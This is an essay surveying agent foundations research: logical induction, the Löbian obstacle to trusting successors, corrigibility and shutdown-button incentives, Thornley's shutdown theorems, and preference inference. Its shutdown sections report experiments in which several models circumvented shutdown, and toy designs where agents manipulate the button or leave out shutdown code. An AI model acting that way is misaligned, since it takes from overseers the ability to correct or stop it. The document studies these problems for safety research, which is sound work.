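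Two similar assumptions were disproved that month. One was about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n numbers that add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps. A cleverer method takes about n², and theorists widely believed that no method could be substantially faster. Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, gives one that takes about n^1.9992. Bill Gasarch had written down his reasons for the old belief two years earlier, and published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One was that many people had tried and failed, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. Theorists had also shown, by translating between problems, that 15 to 20 other problems were equivalent to 3SUM. Those results still held, so the new algorithm led to faster algorithms for all of those problems as well.

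Agent foundations also depends on assumptions, such as the one Dewey doubted, that ideal theories of reasoning will apply to the AI systems people build. If that is false, the theorems will still be true but will lose most of their relevance to safety. Nobody has stated this assumption as exactly as ETH, which was precise enough for someone to refute.

### What carries over to agent foundations

A result counts for more if someone posed the problem first, because the researchers then can't choose the question to suit their answer. For example, MIRI listed logical uncertainty as an open problem in 2014, before its researchers published their work on logical induction. This is weaker evidence than the answer to Valiant's question, because MIRI both posed the problem and announced the solution.

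Agent foundations results can also be judged by whether later work uses them, and the history of NP-completeness gives a rough idea of how soon to expect such use. Karp's reductions came about a year after Cook's paper, and hundreds more followed within the decade. Agent foundations is too small a field to match those numbers, but its first agenda is now twelve years old, so it is fair to ask which of its definitions other people have needed.

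A surprising connection may be the most useful sign of an important result in a small field, because a handful of researchers can find one and it is hard to arrange on purpose. If a definition made for one problem also solves another, it is probably less arbitrary than it looked. This holds even if an AI system finds the connection. When proofs are easy to produce, a theorem is weaker evidence of its author's insight, but it can still show that a definition is fruitful, which matters more for judging a field.

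Agent foundations has no large community that already wants the answers. Fortnow could rank VP ≠ VNP within a day because complexity theorists had cared about the question for decades. Few people are waiting for a new theorem about idealized agents, so a lack of excitement is weak evidence about its quality. Thurston's conjecture also surprised people, but he could take it to several established groups of specialists. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and that the reverse was true for other parts.

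## New theorems as evidence: the case of logical induction

Logical induction is the result people most often cite to show that agent foundations is advancing. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI had listed how to do this as an open problem in its 2014 agenda. MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant developed logical induction and published it with four colleagues in September 2016. In its review of that year, MIRI called it "possibly our most significant technical result to date".

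Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about unproven mathematical statements. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, then that fact is provable, and a provable statement follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". Probability theory says a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, trace this complaint back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

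### Prices, traders and exploitation

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every statement and has to buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 0.75 means a probability of 75%. A slow *deductive process* publishes theorems over time. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

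A *trader* is a program that takes the prices so far and outputs orders to buy and sell. It has to be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to produce its order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its orders also have to change smoothly as prices change, because of statements like "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and buyers profit. Otherwise, it is false and sellers profit. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at any price. If its orders have to change smoothly, there is a price between buying and selling at which it doesn't trade.

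A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. These gains and losses are measured by the value of the trader's cash and shares at the end of each day in every "world", which is any way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far. Across all days and worlds, the values must have a lower bound but no upper bound.

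Suppose that on each day n the reasoner sells shares for 5 cents that pay $1 if the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7. Assume that one in ten of these digits is a 7 and that no efficient program can predict them. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process settles that digit, and then buys a share in the current day's statement. The average share pays 10 cents, so after 1,000 purchases the trader has spent $50 and received about $100. It may lose money at first (forty misses in a row would cost $2), but its average profit settles at 5 cents a share, so its losses are bounded while its total profit grows without limit.

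The trader has to wait between purchases. If it bought a share every day, it would soon hold hundreds of shares in digits that nobody had worked out. As far as the published theorems show, all the shares could be worthless. Its possible losses would then grow by 5 cents a day without limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

If the reasoner set the price at 0.20 instead, a trader could profit by selling, since it would take in 20 cents a share and pay out 10 on average. The reasoner is safe from both strategies only if its prices approach 0.10.

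Traders can even profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Say arithmetic can prove that at least one of two statements is true but can't prove either separately. If the prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5. Once the deductive process publishes that theorem, the twenty shares together are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

A sequence of prices meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader can exploit it. Any computable sequence that does so is a *logical inductor*. The criterion weakens an older argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti that no bookmaker can exploit rational beliefs. Their argument covers all bookmakers, including those who already know every theorem.

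### What the theorems say

Garrabrant and colleagues prove dozens of theorems about the properties of logical inductors. They usually argue that if an inductor lacked a given property, some efficient trader could get rich by trading against it.

The simplest property is convergence, which means that the price Pₙ(φ) of every statement φ approaches a limit, P∞(φ). If the price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. Theorems get 1, refutable statements get 0, and if φ and ψ can't both be true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ). Abram Demski had published a computable method that obeys these laws in the limit in 2012. But a reasoner can obey them in the limit and still assign nonsensical probabilities to each statement until someone proves it.

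The main advance was a method that learns patterns among theorems faster than it can prove them. If an efficient program can list theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability a logical inductor assigns to φₙ on day n, approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although arithmetic can't prove this in general. Anyone can check a single input by running the program, but each run takes far longer than the one before. For large enough n, a logical inductor assigns probability near 1 to "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, long before the run could finish. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

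Prices can also follow patterns that hold only on average. In the π example, Pₙ(φₙ), the price on day n of the claim that the nth chosen digit is a 7, approaches 0.1 as n grows, provided no efficient strategy can pick out digits that are more likely to be 7s, even by using the market's own prices. The price of each claim goes to 0 or 1 once the deductive process reaches that digit.

Logical inductors are *calibrated* in a limited sense. Suppose an efficient program generates a sequence of statements that arithmetic can prove or disprove, and the inductor assigns the nth statement a probability on day n. If infinitely many of these probabilities are near 80%, and the fraction of those statements that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. Calibration alone is a weak property, because a reasoner can cheat by assigning 80% to some statements it is certain are true, which raises the fraction.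 A stronger theorem rules out any bias that an efficient method could detect, again when the frequencies converge. When truths come in ever longer runs, the frequency may never converge, and a logical inductor can look badly calibrated for long stretches.

Other theorems concern a logical inductor's beliefs about its own prices. It learns what they are, up to a vanishing error. Let χₙ be the statement "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8". Then Pₙ(χₙ) → 0.8, and the price ends up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The *self-trust* theorem says roughly that

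E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The probability of φ, on the assumption that its later price will be above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if the current price is low. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual one, because the sharp version fails for self-referring statements like χₙ.

### How to build one

"Logical Induction" constructs a logical inductor by combining all the efficient traders into a single firm and setting prices that the firm can't exploit. A computer can list every efficient trader by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping the program when it reaches the limit. The firm runs a version of trader k with each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies that version's orders by 2^(−k−b). Before this scaling, a version with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so the firm's total losses stay within $2. If any trader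 on the list could exploit the prices, the firm would exploit them too, because it copies that trader's orders at a fixed scale.

Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. Consider an adjustment that raises the price of everything the firm would buy and lowers the price of everything it would sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm finds a close approximation by trying sets of prices one after another. It allows the firm to gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, which adds up to at most $1 in total. So the firm doesn't exploit the prices, and neither does any efficient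 trader.

### What it can't do

The logical induction algorithm is too inefficient for any practical use. MIRI described it as "computable (though inefficient)" when announcing "Logical Induction", which itself calls the account "ultimately impractical". The algorithm finds prices by brute-force search, and its running time depends on arbitrary choices such as the order in which it lists the traders.

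The guarantees also don't specify when they take effect. In the π example, suppose the digit at position 10ⁿ takes until day 10ⁿ to settle. The trader buys its first share on day 1, its second on day 10 and its third on day ten billion. It would eventually exploit the prices, but correcting them could take an extremely long time. "Logical Induction" also proves that, for any logical inductor whose theory can describe computations, no computable rule can give, for every provable statement, the time it takes for the price to come within a given distance of 1. With such a rule, you could decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible.

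Another theorem shows that if you change a logical inductor's prices on only a finite number of days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor. So no finite record of an AI system's beliefs could show whether the system meets the criterion. To find faults in a real system with logical induction, an engineer would need a stronger version with time limits. The paper leaves the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem.

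A logical inductor also has no way to concentrate its computation on a question you need answered, such as whether a particular bridge design is safe.

### The two earlier papers

Garrabrant's group had published two partial solutions in April 2016. According to MIRI, these solutions divided logical uncertainty into two subproblems, which logical induction then solved together. One concerned statistical patterns, such as those in the digits of π, and the other concerned logical relations, such as when two statements can't both be true.

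Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied how to predict computations too large to run from the results of smaller ones. The usual approach is to follow whichever forecaster has the best total score, but this fails when results arrive later and later. Suppose forecasters predict a series of coin tosses, each ten times as often as the one before, and learn each result only after making all their predictions about it. The best forecaster always says 50% and loses a quarter of a point per prediction. A gambler who always says heads loses nothing on each prediction if the toss comes up heads and a full point if it comes up tails. After a toss comes up heads, the gambler's average loss is at most about a tenth of a point per prediction, because that toss accounts for about nine tenths of all the predictions so far. The gambler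 therefore has a better total score than the best forecaster infinitely often.

Their algorithm, EvOp, avoids this by comparing forecasters only on predictions that were each made after the previous one's result was known, as the trader in the π example does. It learns to predict optimally on any subsequence of outcomes where one of its forecasters already does. This guarantee doesn't apply if every forecaster is flawed, and the bounds on how long the learning takes are very weak.

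Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) dealt with logical relations in *Inductive Coherence*. Their main condition applies to any efficient program that lists sets of three statements where it can be proved that exactly one of the three is true. The probabilities of the three statements must approach a total of 1, even if the proofs take far longer to find than the statements take to write down. This implies that probabilities approach 1 on any efficiently listed sequence of theorems. To satisfy the condition, they modified Demski's method, which picks random programs, favouring short ones, and reads their outputs as claims about which statements are true. Demski's method accepts a program's claims if they are consistent with those already accepted, and a statement's probability is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims.

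Neither solution covered the other subproblem. Inductive coherence requires the probabilities of the ten possible values of a digit to add up to 1, but it doesn't require each to be about 10%, so it allows 91% for 7 and 1% for each of the others. EvOp can find the 10%, but it doesn't ensure that its predictions about related statements are consistent with each other. There is also no obvious way to merge the algorithms, since EvOp chooses a forecaster by its record and the other method builds up a consistent set of claims.

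The market met both goals because traders can profit from both kinds of mistake. If the ten prices add up to 1.2, a trader can sell one share of each, collect $1.20 and pay out $1. If the price of a 7 is 0.91, a trader can sell those shares and win nine times out of ten. "Logical Induction" proves that every logical inductor is inductively coherent. It also uses an idea from earlier work, judging predictions only after earlier results are known, to handle cases like the repeated coin tosses.

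This history is better evidence of progress than a count of papers. The two April papers were correct, but logical induction largely replaced them and their definitions. A reviewer who counted the three results as three separate advances would have missed this.

### An unexpected use

MIRI had planned to do less work on Vingean reflection in 2016 because it had seen no major advance since late 2012 and thought it needed other tools first. Then logical induction proved "surprisingly useful" for several *tiling* problems, which concern how an agent can approve of a successor that reasons the same way and will in turn approve of its own successor.

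A logical inductor based on arithmetic gets around part of the obstacle that Gödel's theorem poses here, by learning from experience to trust arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The probability it assigns to the general claim that arithmetic has no contradiction at all stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit. The self-trust theorem gives a similar result about the inductor's own later probabilities.

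This surprising connection is more convincing as evidence because MIRI planned to move away from the topic. Still, the result addresses only part of the original problem. Self-trust concerns a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs, which it reaches by the same method. An AI that builds a successor may have to trust a different design, and it has to trust the successor's actions as well as its beliefs.

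### How much the result counts for

Logical induction does well on the criterion that a problem be posed before it is solved. Besides MIRI's 2014 agenda, the evidence includes the 2016 paper's list of seventeen properties that people had wanted from reasoning about mathematics, many of them proposed decades earlier by philosophers and logicians such as Good, Haim Gaifman, Leonard Savage and Ian Hacking. MIRI's researchers aimed for just two, that the method be computable and that no efficient trader be able to exploit it, and ten others followed. They compiled the list themselves, but Savage's requirements date from 1967, so they can't have been invented to suit the result.

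The algorithm lacks three of the other five properties, and it is unclear whether it has the remaining two. One of the three requires the probability of a general claim to approach 1 as the reasoner checks more of its instances, which is impossible for any computable algorithm with coherent limits. The other two are efficiency and the ability to focus on questions that matter for a decision, which an engineer would need most.

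The number of properties that follow from the criterion is impressive but slightly misleading. The criterion rules out every pattern of error that an efficient trader could profit from, so we should expect it to rule out many particular errors. The existence theorem is the most important part of the paper because it shows, surprisingly, that a computable procedure can satisfy such a broad criterion.

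Logical induction also meets two of the standards that MIRI's researchers had set for clarity. Yudkowsky expected good ideas to have simple cores, and the core of this one fits in a sentence, although the proofs fill an appendix of about fifty pages. Soares asked whether anyone could write a program for the problem given enormous computing power, and someone has. However, logical induction lacks the kind of support that computability gained when Turing's and Church's definitions proved equivalent. Vanessa Kosoy, then a MIRI research associate, developed a separate approach to logical uncertainty in the same year, based on the best estimates an efficient program can make. MIRI presented it as an independent line of research and did not claim that the two theories were equivalent.

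The evidence is weakest on later use. Two of the uses were by MIRI, which produced the result: its work on tiling depended directly on the theorems, and in 2016 its researchers also began applying logical inductors to decision theory. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents the criterion again, as a "partial solution" to the problem that real reasoners don't know all the consequences of their beliefs. The logical induction paper also received outside recognition in a favourable expert review, which helped MIRI win a larger grant.

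*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) is a more informative case because it engages seriously with logical induction but takes a different approach. It studies how to estimate mathematical quantities from heuristic arguments, which are reasons that fall short of proof. A logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far, so it may assign the right probability to a statement without any argument about that statement in particular. The 2024 paper is instead about estimates that follow from the arguments themselves. The two projects address a shared problem, but the later one doesn't depend on the earlier theorems being true.

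Researchers still cite the result ten years later. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, introduces it after discussing programs that cooperate only if they can prove something about each other within a fixed limit. Such programs treat a statement as either proved or not, and the paper presents logical induction as one way to assign intermediate probabilities. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites it alongside other MIRI work on reasoners that must predict worlds containing reasoners like themselves.

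These later papers show that logical induction has become a standard reference on the problem it addresses. NP-completeness had a much larger effect on later work, since hundreds of results within a decade depended on Cook's theorem being correct.

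## Impossibility theorems and failed proposals as evidence

Logical induction is a positive result because researchers wanted a procedure with certain properties and found one. Several other well-known results in agent foundations are negative. They are proofs that no object can meet all of a set of requirements, or demonstrations that a proposed design fails.

A single failed proposal means little, because there is no limit to the number of bad designs people can invent. It is more informative if the reason it failed applies to many designs and identifies an assumption that could be dropped. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem did this for voting. Arrow wanted a rule that turns voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the group should too. The group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how voters rank those two, and no single voter should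 always get their way. Arrow proved that no rule meets these conditions for every possible set of rankings. Economists could then ask what would follow from dropping each condition. For instance, if all voters rank candidates by closeness on one left–right scale, majority voting gives a consistent group ranking.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem had a similar effect in logic. David Hilbert had hoped to prove by elementary means that mathematics is free of contradiction. After Gödel, logicians turned to measuring how much stronger a theory must be to prove another consistent. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 belongs to this line of work and is the source of the best-known negative result in agent foundations.

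### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, about an agent that takes an action only after proving, in a fixed theory T such as ordinary arithmetic, that the action is safe. This agent, the parent, is deciding whether to build another agent, the child, that follows the same rule with the same theory. By inspecting the child's code, the parent can prove "if the child takes action b, then T proves that b is safe". To approve the child, the parent must infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe".

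People move from "T proves φ" to φ without noticing, but T mostly can't. We write □φ for "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof starts from the assumption that T proves □φ → φ and uses Gödel's technique to build a sentence L that is equivalent to "□L → φ".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → φ, which is what L amounts to. T also proves □L, because it can check its own proof of L. So T proves φ.
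2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
3. Combining this with the assumption □φ → φ, T proves □L → φ. But that is L, so T proves L.
4. By step 1, T proves φ.

The parent can therefore trust the child's proof that b is safe only if T already proves that b is safe. If the parent had to find all those proofs in advance, there would be little point in building a smarter child. Adding □φ → φ to T as a general axiom is worse, because the case where φ is "0 = 1" lets T prove that 0 = 1.

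A parent can trust a child that uses a weaker theory, but then every generation is weaker than the one before. An agent that starts a hundred levels up runs out of levels after a hundred generations. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because any descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many steps.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two partial ways around Löb's argument. One uses an endless chain of theories in which theory number n trusts the next if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Each theory can prove this condition for its own n, but none can prove it for every n, which blocks the argument. The agent can then build successors forever without their falling below a fixed strength, but it also believes that set theory is inconsistent. The other way adds an unknown number k to the theory. The agent trusts its successor's proofs as long as k is above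 zero, and each act of trust lowers k by one. From outside we can see that k may be as large as we like, but it's unclear what k would mean to the agent.

Nik Weaver took up the problem within the year, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He called the existing constructions clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor". He also pointed out that the problem is easy to avoid by letting the second agent look for proofs but never act.

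The result depends on the assumption that an agent acts only on proofs. In April 2013 Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors is one example of what such reasoning makes possible. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that the obstacle doesn't apply to heuristic estimates either.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched proofs that certain expected-utility maximizers have no reason to modify themselves. Their simpler theorem for one of these agents needed what they called a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. A later version replaces this with several narrower assumptions. The strongest is that the agent's estimate of its future choice's value is at least as high as the value of the best choice available.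 They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. So designing agents that don't rely on proofs avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem but leaves part of the original difficulty of trusting a decision without foreseeing it. In *understanding trust project update*, Demski describes a second paper, in which any action may disrupt the agent's computation, as an incremental improvement.

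Demski has said he lost interest in the Löbian approach because the probabilistic results look strong enough and rely on less suspicious devices. This is a clear case of a negative result changing a researcher's focus. The obstacle also appears outside MIRI's setting. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent when they describe agents that can reason about themselves in this way. It offers two logics that avoid the problem.

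### The off switch

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing its task, and its programmers have a 50% chance of pressing its shutdown button. If they press it, the agent gets 2 points for shutting down. On average it expects 6 points. If it can spend 1 point to make sure nobody presses the button, it ends up with 9, so it does. If the programmers instead offer 20 points for shutting down, the agent expects 15, and it would spend 1 point to get the button pressed and end up with 19, for example by doing something alarming.

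Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to whether it is blown up. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. He adjusted the AI's utility in the worlds where the explosives go off so that its average there equalled the average in the worlds where they don't. Before any explosion, the AI then makes the same choices however likely the explosion is. Armstrong wanted a quantum measurement as the trigger, partly because his formula would divide zero by zero if the AI became certain that one outcome was impossible. He also warned that a self-improving AI might undermine the arrangement.

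*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) tests a variation of this. Its agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. If nobody presses, the agent gets the utility of its normal goal. If somebody does, it gets the utility of a shutdown goal plus a correction that makes its expected total equal to what it expects when nobody presses. The paper proves that this agent shuts down when told to and won't sacrifice anything just to change the chance of a press, but the design still fails.

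Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can either watch the coin or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Nobody else presses the button.

| Action | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 10 (button pressed, correction paid) | 10 |

With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected score without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore gains by arranging its own shutdown whenever its luck is bad. If it can't reach the button, it may commit to doing damage after bad luck so that the programmers will press the button.

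The agent also won't ensure that the things it builds obey shutdown commands. For example, it might be writing software for heavy machinery and could save 1 point of effort by leaving out the code that obeys those commands. Under the shutdown goal, it might lose 1,000 points if the machines keep running. The correction cancels that loss and keeps the saving, so the agent leaves the code out, however small the saving and however large the damage. Armstrong's own version avoided this failure, but his agent acted as if it had false beliefs and took bad gambles.

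Soares and colleagues traced the machinery problem to their requirement that the agent behave exactly as its normal goal demands until someone presses the button. Such an agent can't sacrifice any progress toward that goal to keep the button working. They thought the coin problem might be easier to fix, by having the agent reason about what would happen if nobody pressed the button instead of treating "nobody pressed it" as evidence about the coin. They did not prove that every possible utility function fails.

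Other researchers have since proposed ways round the problem. In the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), an AI that wants what a human wants, but is unsure what that is, accepts shutdown because the human's decision is evidence of what the human wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues that this requires an AI that already has the right aim, and gives a construction meant to work with any goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent with a small set of safety values can meet five requirements adapted from the 2015 paper if its overseers are reasonably vigilant. When the AI learns these values imperfectly, the probability of a violation stays within a stated bound. An engineer could measure the learning errors and check whether the bound holds.

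There is no consensus that this settles the matter. *The Veto Variable* (2026), published a year later, still treats the problem of building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as unsolved.

Some philosophers have responded to the 2015 paper by accepting one of the incentives it warned about. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that an AI able to escape human control would switch itself off. The remaining danger is that the AI manipulates people into pressing the button, which Goldstein argues is less serious than it looks. The published failures have also saved people some effort. A forum reader thought of a fix for the shutdown problem in a few minutes and couldn't find a flaw. Demski suggested looking at Armstrong's old papers, and the fix turned out to be very similar to utility indifference.

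### Thornley's theorems

The 2015 theorems apply to agents that maximize expected utility. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) set out to cover a wider class of agents. His agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These attempts change the probability of a press, but not what happens after the button is pressed or what happens if it isn't.

His first theorem has six conditions. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which others are available, and its preferences are transitive. It prefers a higher chance of the better of two outcomes. Shifting probability between two outcomes doesn't matter to it if it is indifferent between them. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It cares only about the results of manipulating the button, not the manipulation itself. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the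 outcome where the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.

Thornley's second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether it is shut down, because a slight improvement to one of two equally good options is enough to end its indifference. For example, an agent that was indifferent between shutting down now and running for another day would want to keep running if the day became slightly more productive. According to the third theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will accept losses early on to influence the shutdown button later, and more patient agents will accept larger losses.

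Thornley wanted people to use the theorems as a checklist. Anyone who wants to be sure that an agent won't manipulate its shutdown button has to be sure that it violates at least one of their conditions. For each condition, Thornley asked whether training could produce a useful agent that violates it, and whether violating it would help. On a first look, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

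His own proposal gives up *completeness*, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. The agent would have preferences among trajectories of the same length, but not between trajectories of different lengths. Unlike indifference, this lack of preference can persist when one option improves slightly, so making an extra day more productive doesn't give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* points out that the agent also doesn't need to be uncertain about its goals, as it does in the off-switch game. Researchers disagree about whether a capable agent could keep such preferences.

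Here, as with Arrow's theorem, a theorem led to a design by showing what to give up. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article about interrupting AI agents, shows that the work also has readers outside the field. It uses the theorems to argue that the properties that make an agent useful can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the sixth condition. His dog wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. Thorstad takes this to show that we have to distinguish what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers given a request. An AI might likewise do its task and still prefer to leave the button alone. The example is better evidence that an agent will obey a request than that it won't try to avoid one, because a dog that expects to hear "drop it" can run out of earshot. But a designer could try to build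 in an aversion to interfering with the button, and Thornley's theorem wouldn't apply to the resulting agent. Thorstad also argues that the solutions offered so far impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss in the AI's performance.

### Preferences can't be read off behaviour

Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied a different idea, that an AI could work out what people want by watching what they do. People make mistakes, so the AI has to infer both a person's goals and how well the person pursues them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) concludes that choosing the simplest explanation of the person's behavior isn't enough to identify the goals.

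Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket every week. She may enjoy the tickets and be choosing sensibly. She may want to get rich and misjudge her chances. Or she may hate lotteries and consistently do the opposite of what she wants. Her purchases fit all three explanations, though a helpful machine ought to treat her quite differently in each case. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because there are three explanations that fit any behaviour at all:

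- She is perfectly rational, and her only goal is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational, and her goal is the reverse of that.
- Her goals have no effect on what she does, so they could be anything.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule these out, even though they sound contrived. The true explanation can be written as two programs, one for her goals and one for how she turns goals into actions. Running the second on the first computes her behaviour. Adding a few lines that give her a point for doing whatever this computation outputs produces the first of the contrived explanations. However complicated she is, it is only those few lines longer than the true one. It could even be shorter, because describing what she does may take less information than also separating her goals from her mistakes.

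The argument assumes that behaviour is the only evidence and that simplicity is the only guide. Giving up either assumption means presupposing something about people, for example that they choose better options more often than worse ones, or that regret indicates a mistake. *The Veto Variable* applies the point to the off-switch game, where the AI has to treat a human's decision to intervene as a reasonably rational signal.

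This result applies most widely of the four, because it doesn't depend on how the AI works. It is less clear whether the result changed anyone's plans, because people who train systems on human choices already made assumptions about how people err. The theorem shows why they can't replace those assumptions with more data or a better learning algorithm.

### Sweeping claims and narrow ones

Recent papers have claimed far more general impossibilities. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five proofs that alignment rests on a contradiction. In one, Yao argues that safe policies have "measure zero", which roughly means that a policy picked at random would have no chance of being safe. But nobody picks policies at random, and things with measure zero can be easy to find, as whole numbers are among the real numbers. Yao also argues that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, which means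 that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Such results concern the hardest cases, and engineers can choose to build systems that are easier to check.

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) rules out debate between AIs, interpretability research, automated safety checks and other approaches on the grounds that the systems involved can approximate any function. But we can't tell which function a particular training process will produce just from knowing which functions that type of model can represent.

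The more useful results are narrower. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies training that never reduces the probability of any output to zero, combined with filters that have limited computing power. A designer can tell whether a system fits that description. It also cites a 2025 result by Qiu, in the tradition of Arrow's impossibility theorem, that under realistic limits on learning, no method of combining people's preferences meets certain natural conditions of fairness and independence.

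### Theorems about designs nobody would build

A critic can accept all these proofs and still question whether they matter, since a theorem about an idealized agent may rule out only a design that nobody was going to build. This objection is most serious for the Löbian obstacle, because the leading AI systems of 2026 don't search for a formal proof before each action.

In an early forum debate, one participant suggested requiring every self-modification to come with a proof of its safety. A defender of MIRI's work answered that this was the obvious strategy the research had started from. The defender added that informal reasoning might not be enough, because an AI that modifies itself a billion times needs enormous confidence in each change. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about a thousand would. This is a good reason to want something stronger than ordinary judgement,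 but it assumes that AI systems will rewrite themselves that often without outside checks. A commenter on Demski's project asked whether researchers could avoid much of the difficulty by assuming a learning algorithm with some fixed part that the AI never rewrites. Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm, nobody can rule out that agents with their own views on self-improvement will arise inside it.

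Soares and colleagues defended their toy model more modestly. They expected its framework to look nothing like the eventual solution, and studied it to learn how such incentives arise. On that view, the coin and the arm were useful because they exposed a mistake that is easy to make when reasoning in words.

Thornley's theorems are less exposed to the objection, because they apply to any system that meets their conditions, however it was built. The open question is whether real systems meet them. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero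 for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply.

Behaviour that changes this much with the wording doesn't look like a stable preference for staying on, which the first theorem requires. Researchers could also check some of Thornley's conditions directly, for instance by testing whether a model's choice between two outcomes changes when they add a third.

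## The problems in MIRI's 2014–2016 agendas a decade later

MIRI's problem lists offer another check on progress, because they record what the researchers wanted to know before they knew what they would find. The 2014 agenda lists fifteen problems. The 2016 agenda lists eight, but four of those largely restate earlier ones, so there are about nineteen in all. Researchers have fully answered very few of them as posed. More often they have solved part of a problem or replaced it with a different one.

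### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

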